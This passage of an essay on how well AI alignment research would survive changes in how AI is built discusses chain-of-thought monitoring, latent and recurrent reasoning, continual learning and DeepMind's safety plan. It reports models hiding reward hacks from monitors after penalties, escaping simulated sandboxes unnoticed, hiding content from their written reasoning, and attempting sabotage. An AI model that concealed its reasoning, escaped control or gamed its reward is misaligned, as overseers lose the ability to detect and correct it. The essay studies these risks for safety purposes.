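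The researchers trained each network on short inputs and tested whether it still worked on longer ones. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, they recovered programs for all eight tasks where the network worked on longer inputs and for none of the three where it failed. On a set of artificial languages, they recovered programs for 9 of the 14 where the network worked on longer inputs and for none of the 3 where it failed. This suggests that a readable program can be extracted only if the network has learned something like one. A network that has learned a patchwork of special cases may have no short program to extract, and a network trained on refund decisions, with all their exceptions, could easily be like this.

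Huang and colleagues also counted a program as successful if it matched the network on 90% of inputs. A match that close is good evidence about how the network works, but it would be a poor safety guarantee, because the harmful behaviour could occur on the other 10%.

For larger models, researchers have produced programs for only some of the parts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict which earlier tokens each attention head will attend to. Across three language models of up to about 3 billion weights, replacing a quarter of the heads' attention patterns with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. Some of those heads did very little to begin with. In one model, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

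### What has to be rebuilt

The general method of interpretability research carries over to several kinds of system. Researchers have recorded activations, looked for patterns in them and intervened to test what they found in transformers, recurrent networks, diffusion models and a chess program trained without human data. The method requires only a system that they can record and rerun. A funder who expects AI to change might put interpretability first because they consider it the most portable part of alignment research.

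The tools made with that method are much less portable. A probe trained on one network gives meaningless results on another, because the same neuron does something different there. Catalogues of features can change even when the network doesn't. When Young retrained the sparse autoencoder from different random starting weights, the broad types of feature appeared in similar numbers, but under 1% of individual features had a close match. Tools can still work after smaller changes to a model. Wang and colleagues found that features in the diffusion models stayed stable through post-training.

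It is therefore too strong to call interpretability the most portable method. Tests of the refund program's decisions, and outside limits such as the €500 rule, don't need access to the program's internals. Interpretability does carry over better than reading a model's written reasoning, which requires a model that reasons in words.

Rebuilding the tools also takes time. Mamba-2 appeared in 2024, but Young's features for its memory updates did not appear until 2026. A lie detector for a new kind of system would take even longer if researchers first had to collect known examples of the system lying. If developers adopted a new architecture quickly, they could sell products built on it well before anyone had the tools to inspect them.

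## What happens to oversight if models stop reasoning in words or keep learning after release?

Before it acts or answers, a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, which a person or another AI system can check for signs of trouble without special tools. Developers could lose this check, even if they keep using deep learning, if their models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Testing before release could also lose much of its value if models keep learning afterwards.

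### Why long reasoning passes through text

For each token, a transformer passes numbers up through its layers, and the last layer determines the next token. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text the model writes, because each new token enters the first layer on the next round.

A model with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 sequential steps of a calculation before it has to write a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can chain together up to 100,000 steps.

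In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. They expect people to be able to understand this text by default because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use language as people do. Without that tendency, a model could still use the chain of thought as working memory but give ordinary words private meanings. So monitoring the chain of thought depends on both the transformer's architecture and the prior learned from human data.

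The refund program might write that a customer has claimed three times this month and that the photo matches one from an earlier claim. If it is about to cheat, it may write that down too, for example that it can get credit for a case just by marking it closed. Models that exploited flaws in their reward have written things like "Let's hack". The usual training of reasoning models does little to discourage this, because the reward depends only on the final result. A monitor that detects such a sentence can block the action or send the case to an employee. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

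But a refund decision seldom needs 100 dependent steps, so the program could make it without writing anything down. Whether it writes out its reasons then depends on habit. Korbak and colleagues think this habit is still useful for monitoring but may not last. Even on a hard task, a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its activations. The researchers hope that the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, need enough planning to leave traces in the text. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, and to count any loss of readability against an architecture when choosing one.

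### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut, a 2024 design whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought", removes the writing step. Ordinarily, the software turns the last layer's output *h* into probabilities, picks one token, and feeds that token back in. Coconut can feed *h* itself back in:

ordinary model: next input = token chosen from *h*
Coconut: next input = *h*

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A model that reasons with such lists instead of words can keep several possibilities open, which is attractive to developers, but a monitor then has no text to read.

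Recurrent-depth models instead run the same block of layers several times before writing each token. If *e* is the input and *F* is the block, the internal state changes like this:

*s*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₖ, *e*)

Repeating four layers 32 times allows 128 dependent steps, and repeating them 250 times allows 1,000, with no extra weights. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but fewer tasks require it to, so monitoring more often depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning.

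In September 2026, the press reported that a leading model, OpenAI's Astra, would have recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch, which relied on The Information. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. That fits the report, but it could have other causes. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected at once, pointing out in *Red Alert* (2026) that OpenAI itself had admitted that better monitoring might have prevented an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

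Researchers could try to read the internal states with probes and similar methods, though they would have to rebuild those tools for the new design. Korbak and colleagues also suggest studying hybrids that do some reasoning internally but keep part of it visible.

### Models that need fewer words

Developers can lose readable reasoning even with an ordinary architecture. AISI has been tracking the problem in pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

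One of their tests gives models mathematics problems and doesn't let them write any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. Mathematics is a narrow test, and this result doesn't show that a model could silently plan sabotage that would take a person 40 minutes to plan. But the hope that dangerous plans must appear in the text depends on a limit to silent reasoning, and on this test that limit has risen nearly sevenfold.

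AISI also instructed models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running AI systems, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, which gives some support to the idea that elaborate misbehaviour is easier to notice.

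OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write, and looked for what affects these abilities. Silent reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a fall in the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers it from about 7.4 to 6.7.

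A plausible reason for the link is that documents often give the answer to a sum without the working, and a model that predicts such answers well has to do the sum inside its layers. If this is right, silent reasoning comes from predicting text well, which is what pretraining is meant to improve, and developers can't avoid it without making their base models worse. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

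The evidence on control is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more post-training and longer reasoning made them worse. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make them better. Control probably depends on the details of the training, and it also varies between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, and that nobody knew because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out.

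*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer do the job OpenAI relies on it for. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also damage written reasoning by training on it. For example, they might try to stop a model from cheating by penalising sentences in which it plans to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects of mistakenly applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning in a small training run, separate from any production model.

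Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual hacks increased as much as their signs did, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model never mentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

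Because of the penalty, hacking openly earned less reward than hacking silently, so training favoured silence. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A model's reasoning may stop revealing misbehaviour even if training never penalises the reasoning itself. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated, and the admission disappeared from its reasoning too. The same weights produce both texts, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. A retailer who trained the refund program not to mention internal shortcuts to customers could also train it to leave them out of the reasoning the monitor reads.

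Korbak and colleagues think that training a model to reason in safer ways might improve its behaviour enough to justify making it a little harder to monitor. Google's run shows how hard it would be to tell whether its behaviour had really improved, because visible cheating would also drop if the training had worked.

### Testing assumes fixed weights

A retailer that tests the refund program before release assumes that customers will deal with the same program, which is true if its weights are frozen. If the program averaged one serious mistake per 1,000 decisions, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent test requests without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A retailer that sees no serious mistakes in those tests can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, as long as real requests resemble the tests and the program doesn't behave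 differently when it detects a test.

With continual learning, the weights θ change after each day's cases:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (what the program learned on day *t*)

The retailer tested θ₀, but by day 90 customers are dealing with θ₉₀, which has been updated 90 times on cases that nobody selected. If customers who complain for long enough usually get paid, and paying them closes the case, the program may drift towards paying the most persistent customers. If forty branches each run their own copy, the copies will soon differ from one another, and the 3,000 tests won't apply to any of them.

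Learning in use also corrects some faults, such as the habit of paying anyone who sends a photo. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes worries about systems that learn much more than this, and compares them with science, in which people produce new ideas, throw out the wrong ones, and build on the rest. In Byrnes's view, the AI models available in 2025 couldn't do all of this to any significant degree, because they lost what they had worked out in use once it was no longer in the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once.

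A system without that limit would keep finding options and forming concepts that its testers had never considered. Byrnes thinks even one that started with good intentions would turn into a different AI as it ran. The refund program might learn to settle claims by offering store credit, or start sorting customers into types that have no name. Tests before release could not cover decisions that the program only later became able to make.

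Continued learning also makes investigations harder. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing before release, monitoring in use and investigating after an incident. If the program pays a fraudster in March and the investigator arrives in June, the version that made the decision no longer exists unless someone saved it.

### How much models learn in use in 2026

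AI companies still release their leading models as numbered versions, generally with weights that don't change in use. But agents write notes in one session and read them in the next. These notes can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, so testing an agent without notes covers only how it behaves before it has written any. People can read and search the notes and delete bad entries, which they can't do with a change spread over billions of weights. Keeping what a system learns in text therefore preserves a way to oversee it, as keeping its reasoning in text does.

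Some developers already update weights frequently. In 2025 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described retraining the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. Each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it, which leaves a short time for testing. The same year, researchers at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training examples and updates its weights on them. After repeated updates, the model did worse on what it had learned earlier. This forgetting gives companies a commercial reason to keep weights frozen, but they would also profit from solving it, since customers would like an assistant that learns their business as a new employee does.

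### Can a weaker system supervise one that keeps learning?

People can't review every decision an AI system makes, so developers use amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other, more capable ones. In a simple form of this, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical practice, one frontier agent reviews another's actions and reasoning. The supervisor can be less capable than the system it reviews because it can spend longer on each decision, work as a team of copies, and check only a sample.

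If the supervisor checks a share *f* of decisions at random and recognises a bad one with probability *d*, its chance of catching at least one of *n* bad decisions is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

Suppose the refund program makes 5,000 bad decisions in a year and the supervisor checks 1 in 1,000 of all decisions. If the supervisor recognises 80% of the bad decisions it checks, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one. If it recognises only 5%, the chance is 22%.

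Byrnes objects that continual learning makes *d* small. In his example, an AI spends six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company, and every later decision builds on what it has learned. A supervisor without that knowledge can't judge one output in isolation. To check even 0.1% of the outputs, it would have to redo nearly the whole project.

The refund program could put its supervisor in the same position. Suppose it refuses a claim even though the carrier's record shows that the delivery was twelve days late. To the supervisor, this clearly violates the ten-day rule. But over six months, the program has concluded that one depot records its deliveries days after they happen. That conclusion may be correct, or it may just be a pretext for refusing claims to save money.

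Byrnes also doubts that a weaker AI could supervise brain-like AGI. Nobody knows how to make even a weak system of that kind trustworthy, so there might be no supervisor to start with. Byrnes considers language models trustworthy enough, but in 2025 didn't think they were competent enough to make a huge difference. Progress since then has weakened that judgement. To follow a stronger system's work, a trusted supervisor would also have to learn the same new concepts and options, which could change its motives too.

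Accountants still audit companies they could never run. They pick a few entries and ask for the documents behind them. Similarly, with a complete log of the program's inputs and actions, a supervisor could ask why it treats the depot as unreliable, then check the forty deliveries that support the claim, without repeating six months of work. This works well for lessons the program can state, but badly when a judgment has built up from thousands of small weight changes or when the stated reason isn't the one that produced the decision.

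Saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, narrow the gap in knowledge more directly. The retailer could use last week's copy of the refund program as the supervisor, since it has already learned about the depot. Storage is no obstacle, because a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and a year of daily copies would take up 730 terabytes. But last week's copy has every fault that is more than a week old, and if each weekly copy approves the next, the program could gradually change in ways that nobody would have allowed all at once. The retailer would also have to compare the current program with the original on cases that people can judge themselves.

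The retailer could also separate learning from use again. One copy would learn from the week's cases without deciding any, and replace the working version on Sunday if it passed 3,000 tests. The test results would then apply to the program customers actually use, but new learning could take a week to reach them. The test cases have to stay out of the training data and change regularly, or the program may just learn to pass them. This kind of testing is practical for refunds but not for an agent that runs a project for six months, because nobody can wait for 3,000 such projects to finish. Developers of such an agent would have to rely more on limits that hold regardless of what it has learned, such as requiring a person's approval before it does anything that can't be undone.

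## Which alignment research assumes that deep learning will continue?

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explicitly assumes that developers will keep building the most capable systems within the current paradigm. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of the plan's methods will no longer be appropriate, and the team expects to have to "fundamentally reconsider our approach". The team worries less about deep learning stalling. Much of its research would lose its relevance, but AI abilities would also nearly stop growing, so there would be less danger to prevent.

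DeepMind defines the current paradigm by three ideas: using ever more computation and data, turning them into abilities through learning and search, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. This definition is broad. It doesn't mention language or human data, and DeepMind gives AlphaGo as one example. Brain-like AGI would arguably fit most of the definition, since it would learn and plan.

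The plan covers less than DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm does. It deals with models trained by gradient descent and leaves systems that edit their own weights to future research. It also postpones goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it forms new concepts in use. A system could therefore fit the definition and still need methods that the plan doesn't contain.

### How the plan follows from the assumption

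If future systems learn and search, training them requires a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. People can't supply that signal alone once a system's work is too difficult for them to judge, so the plan relies on amplified oversight. The judgements cover only actions that come up in training, so developers also need "robust training", which means looking for situations where the system fails and training it on those too. Fully reviewing every action would take too many resources, so a less demanding monitor has to select the actions that get a full review.

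Suppose the refund program makes a million decisions a year and a full review of one decision costs €5. Reviewing everything would cost €5 million. If a monitor costs €0.01 per decision and sends the most suspicious 1% to full review, the retailer pays €10,000 for monitoring and €50,000 for reviews.

A hand-coded program has no use for most of this, because no training signal shapes it. The retailer could still monitor its decisions.

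DeepMind also thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favours methods that developers could quickly add to their existing training. Tice and colleagues give similar advice. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it costs little, and adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text requires no new algorithm or architecture. This advice is sensible, but a technique that fits closely into today's training process may also depend more on it.

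In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which conditions would make each of seven alignment techniques fail. The three that are easiest to add to today's training share almost all their weaknesses. These are preference training, preference training with AI ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

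Shared weaknesses matter because developers hope to combine many imperfect techniques. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 1 in 10. Dung and Mai don't list a change of paradigm among their failure conditions, but it would also make techniques fail together. A 20% chance of a change that disabled all ten would make the chance of total failure at least 20%, however reliable the techniques were otherwise.

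*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still recommends the plan as the best account of the DeepMind team's overall vision. The team used to avoid work on the immediate priorities of Google's Gemini models, partly because those priorities seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. In the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says the team often looks between three months and five years ahead. The assumption that deep learning will continue is much easier to defend over five years than as a claim about superintelligence.

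The team is preparing in particular for the loss of readable reasoning. It has developed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much step-by-step work a new architecture could do without a monitor being able to see it. If written reasoning stops being useful, the team expects to rely next on AI control, which limits the harm a model could do if it is misaligned, for example by restricting its access to tools.

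### The dispute since 2016

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the field should focus on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built from roughly known methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought people could start immediately, because the alignment proposals of the time depended little on details such as a network's architecture. Even if everything depended on the architecture, knowing it in advance would have limited value. If the likeliest architecture has a 25% chance of being the right one, researchers who bet on it have the same chance of doing useful work, so advance knowledge would make them at most four times as productive.

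Christiano gave prosaic AGI at least a 10% chance, and had a reason to give it more attention than that figure suggests. An hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrives early is more likely to use known methods. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, that early AI is prosaic half the time, and that late AI is prosaic 5% of the time. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is 14%. But if we count the early cases ten times, its share of what matters is

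(0.2 × 10 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) ≈ 37%

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that the evidence for this was weak, and that strong evidence would be valuable because it might persuade developers to hold back.

Gauthier questioned this approach in 2018 with an analogy. New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 horses, whose manure filled the streets and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A city planner would have seen two options, fewer horses or better cleaning. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes instead. Collisions were a danger in both periods, but airbags would not have protected anyone from a runaway horse. A change of paradigm can therefore make safety research useless, either by removing the problem or because the old solution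 no longer works. Gauthier called this the paradigmatic gap.

Gauthier also listed nine features of machine learning that might not last, and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, the leading models still have several of these features, including gradient descent and separate periods of training and use. Others now apply only partly, such as designers specifying in advance what each of an agent's actions does. A language model still picks tokens from a fixed list, but it can use them to write almost any program, so its designers no longer know everything its actions might do.

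In their discussion, Krakovna and Leike scored each feature on the list by how much safety research relied on it and how likely it was to last. They relied heavily on reinforcement learning and would have been very surprised if general AI didn't use it, but they defined it so broadly that few alternatives remained. They also thought that much of the work on choosing good objectives didn't depend on gradient descent, and that it wouldn't be hard to move beyond separate training and use. The last judgement now looks too optimistic, because 3,000 tests before release are weak evidence about a refund program that has since updated itself 90 times.

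They had a good answer to the analogy, though. A planner who imagined extremely fast horses could have invented seat belts and roads closed to pedestrians, which would have helped with cars. The planner might also have worried needlessly about what high speed does to the human body, but they thought a few false alarms were acceptable. Seat belts would have carried over because they deal with speed, which carriages and cars share, while street cleaning dealt with manure, which only horses produce. To judge whether a piece of alignment research would carry over, we therefore need to know which features of an AI system it depends on.

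### What each kind of research needs

The table compares eight kinds of research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. "Helps" means the research would be harder without the feature but still possible. Some entries are debatable.

| Research | Training by feedback | Human-like behaviour at the start | Reasoning in words | Fixed weights | Recordable internals | Small systems that resemble large ones |
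|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Yes | Yes, for complex tasks | No | Helps | No | Helps |
| Amplified oversight and debate | Yes | Helps | Yes | Helps | No | Yes |
| Interpretability | No | Helps | No | Helps | Yes | Helps |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capability and behaviour tests | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Safety cases | No | No | Helps | Usually | Helps | Helps |
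| Reward design for brain-like AGI | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | Helps |
| Agent foundations | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Preference training needs a system that changes in response to ratings. Dung and Mai add that raters have to recognise good work and the reward model has to represent their preferences faithfully. For complex tasks, the system also has to behave sensibly from the start. If the refund program began with random weights, its first replies would be strings of random characters, and raters couldn't tell which of two replies answered the customer better.

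For simple tasks, preference training can start with a randomly initialized network. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which worked because people could tell which of two clumsy movements was closer to a backflip. Preference training doesn't require the model to reason in words, since people rate only the final reply, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's internals. Keeping the weights fixed afterward helps because later learning could undo the training. Small models help because developers can test settings on them with less compute.

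Debate is a form of amplified oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Training then rewards the winning system. One copy of the refund program might argue that a depot records its deliveries late, so the customer's claim is false, while the other looks for a flaw in that argument. The person has to be able to follow the debate, so the systems must argue in words, though they needn't think in words. Dung and Mai point out that people probably couldn't follow a debate between systems above some level of ability, much as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans.

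Debate also depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard parts that its opponent can't find the false one. According to Shah and Farquhar, DeepMind has designed a version in which the opponent gives the probability that each part is true. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is wrong, but it can't, because the question it created is too confusing for it as well.

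In theory, a system could learn its abilities and its honesty together through debate, without pretraining, but Dung and Mai know of no highly general system that anyone has trained this way. Companies would probably add debate to a pretrained model instead. Debate also needs small systems to resemble large ones, because people can check the method only on questions whose answers they know, and have to trust that the results hold for harder ones.

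The five routes supply these features to very different degrees.

| Route | Training by feedback | Human-like behaviour at the start | Reasoning in words | Fixed weights | Recordable internals | Small systems that resemble large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | No | No | No, though people can read the rules | No weights; rules usually fixed | Yes | Partly |
| Whole brain emulation | Possible but unpredictable | Yes | Partly, in speech | Only if frozen | Yes | Unknown |
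| Supervised learning and pretraining | Yes | Yes, with broad human data | Yes, at present | Yes, unless it keeps learning | Yes | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning from a random start | Yes | No | No | Only if frozen | Yes | Unknown |
| Evolutionary search | Scores for whole systems | No | No | Yes, once the search ends | Yes | Unknown |

Today's assistants, which combine pretraining with rewards, come closest to meeting every need, but they only partly meet the last one. For example, presenting insecure code as course material largely prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but not in a much smaller model.

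Brain-like AGI would start from random weights, learn from reward and keep learning in use. Such a system is certain to offer only training by feedback and internals that can be recorded. That rules out monitoring written reasoning and using preference training for complex tasks. Debate would be possible only once the system had learned to argue in words that people understand. Test results would apply only to the version tested, and safety cases would need other kinds of evidence. Only the rows for interpretability, reward design and agent foundations require nothing that this system lacks.

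In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes accepts that people might come to understand any one part of a brain-like AGI's knowledge, but lists four obstacles to relying on this. Some knowledge may be impossible to describe, like the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. Developers would have millions of entries to study. The entries would keep changing, so developers would have to keep pausing the system to look again, and a less careful competitor wouldn't pause.

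Research on reward design is moving slowly. Byrnes, one of the few people working on it for brain-like AGI, moved from neuroscience to the alignment problem in 2025. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he compares the work to wading through waist-deep mud.

Agent foundations research does not depend on any paradigm because it studies what must be true of every agent, whatever its design. One topic is agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, and people at Krakovna and Leike's discussion added this to the list of assumptions that might fail.

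Shah and Farquhar report a recent example of such research, a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that people can work out what this model contains from the agent's behaviour. The proof should apply to both a reward learner and an evolved program. If the refund program can pursue many different goals involving parcels, it must have learned something about how parcels move. But the retailer can't use the theorem to find out whether the program has the goal of paying honest customers, or what code would give it that goal. Agent foundations also makes its own assumption, that dangerous systems will be agents.

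### Would nearly everything be lost?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models on a continuous path to superintelligence. Many of them agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as though they won't.

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, probably before anyone has put it to use. In that case, even portable methods might be ready too late. Researchers took about two years to produce Young's features for Mamba-2's memory, and Mamba-2 differs much less from the transformer than brain-like AGI would. Developers would also have no experience of using earlier versions to learn from. Capability tests would be less informative, because a system that failed one could work out the missing skill a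 week later.

Researchers could rebuild most of their tools for a new kind of system if they had ten years' warning, but with only two years they would have to use whatever was ready. Byrnes therefore wants alignment methods and test procedures for brain-like AGI in place before it looks relevant at all.

Past changes in how AI is built disrupted safety research less, but they were also smaller. Preference training began with simulated robots and Atari games and is now used to train nearly every AI assistant. It is less clear how much interpretability research carried over. When Chris Olah's team moved from image networks to transformers, some observers thought it had to start almost from zero, while others credited its quick progress to skills and ideas from the earlier work. All these systems were neural networks trained by gradient descent, so neither case is much evidence of how well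 safety research would carry over to other kinds of AI.

EURISKO is a better test, because people wrote its starting rules by hand. Lenat's team gave it some protected code, and forty years later Zhang and colleagues suggested the same for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the principle held in a very different kind of system. Each team seems to have had to discover the problem for itself, so researchers may not learn of an earlier lesson even when it still applies to their work.

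### What would carry over?

Experiments would probably carry over to other kinds of AI better than their results would. Researchers could test almost any reward learner on the game in which the coin moves, or on coding tasks that are easy to cheat on, but they couldn't assume they would get the same results. Giving Anthropic's model permission to cheat made it behave better elsewhere, but the same permission might have no effect on a system that had never read human text. A set of questions that reliably detects flattery in language models might detect nothing in another kind of system.

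Institutions could also remain useful if deep learning were replaced. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when the company must add protections, depends on what a model can do, not how it works. Shah and Farquhar believe the framework played a key role in getting Google to start on protections well before they were needed. It would help much less if the new systems came from other developers. DeepMind acknowledges in its plan that its approach to misuse relies on dangerous abilities appearing first in frontier models from a few central developers.

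A gradual change falls between these extremes. *My research agenda and work* says developers will most likely extend language models with continuous learning and executive function, the ability to manage one's own goals and attention. Such a system would still start with human-like behaviour, and researchers could still record its internals, but its weights might no longer be fixed. Based on the table above, this would weaken capability tests and safety cases most, so a researcher who expects this future should start with those.

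### Could today's models do the next round of research?

Current research could also matter indirectly, even if no present technique carries over, because well-aligned models could work out how to align whatever replaces them. DeepMind calls this bootstrapping in its plan. Superintelligence would probably come after AI systems had overtaken human researchers, so DeepMind expects each generation of aligned systems to help align the next, and to do it better than people could.

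Only an aligned model can do alignment research for us. AI control can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it can't make the model try its best at research. Sabotage would also be hard to spot, because people can't easily check new research. The model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks sometimes attempted sabotage.

Byrnes doubts that bootstrapping will work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects language models to remain useful tools, like search engines, rather than become independent researchers. Shah and Farquhar, by contrast, want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive AI research directly.

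Byrnes also objects to relying on AI systems of the new kind. By the time they could help with alignment, he argues, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence, because that might take only a little more trial and error, whereas alignment would require them to foresee problems that nobody had met yet. Language models could start before such systems exist, but they would have only small prototypes to experiment on, plus what neuroscientists know about the brain.

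People would also have to decide whether to believe the results. No program can check whether a proposed reward function would make a new kind of mind care about people. Byrnes points out that incorrect alignment ideas have often impressed people, so a model whose only goal was to impress its developers might succeed without solving the problem. AI systems could help most with the parts of alignment that people can state exactly, such as theorems about agents or proofs about a program's code, because a computer can check every step of a proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy.

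## How likely is a change in how AI is built?

The answer depends on how large a change must be to count. Companies change their training methods every few years but keep using neural networks and gradient descent. Replacing the transformer would be a larger change, and building powerful AI without neural networks would be larger still.

The last big change in training came in 2024, when OpenAI began using much more reinforcement learning (RL) to produce reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and the reasoning model o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around then on three of its four measures. It couldn't isolate the effect of RL, because in the same few months models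 also began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power per answer.

### DeepMind's six claims

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm will continue. It considers whether progress within the paradigm could stall or another paradigm could take over. DeepMind argues against both possibilities with six claims, looking about five years ahead, to 2030.

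1. More computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms have driven progress so far. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing as fast. A study from 2024 looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a training step takes, and concluded that none of them rules out a run in 2030 with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power.
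3. This growth will keep making AI systems more capable.
4. The current paradigm has a head start in skills and capital. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for it, and a rival couldn't use either as efficiently.
5. While the paradigm keeps working, investors have less reason to fund alternatives, which are riskier and take longer to pay off.
6. No mature alternative shows nearly as much promise.

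DeepMind admits that rising costs could weaken the fifth claim. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $8 billion five years later, so a cheaper method would be worth a lot.

The sixth claim is easier to defend because DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly. Its two examples of a real alternative are emulated people and systems that hardly learn. DeepMind's assumption would still hold if systems that learn mainly from reward replaced language models, although that change would undermine much of today's alignment research.

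### Byrnes's case for a shift

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. People can found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, but Byrnes doubts language models ever will. The human cortex shows that some learning algorithm can do this. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, so Byrnes infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. Nobody knows how it works, so researchers could still discover it. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that this would "probably" take 5 to 25 years.

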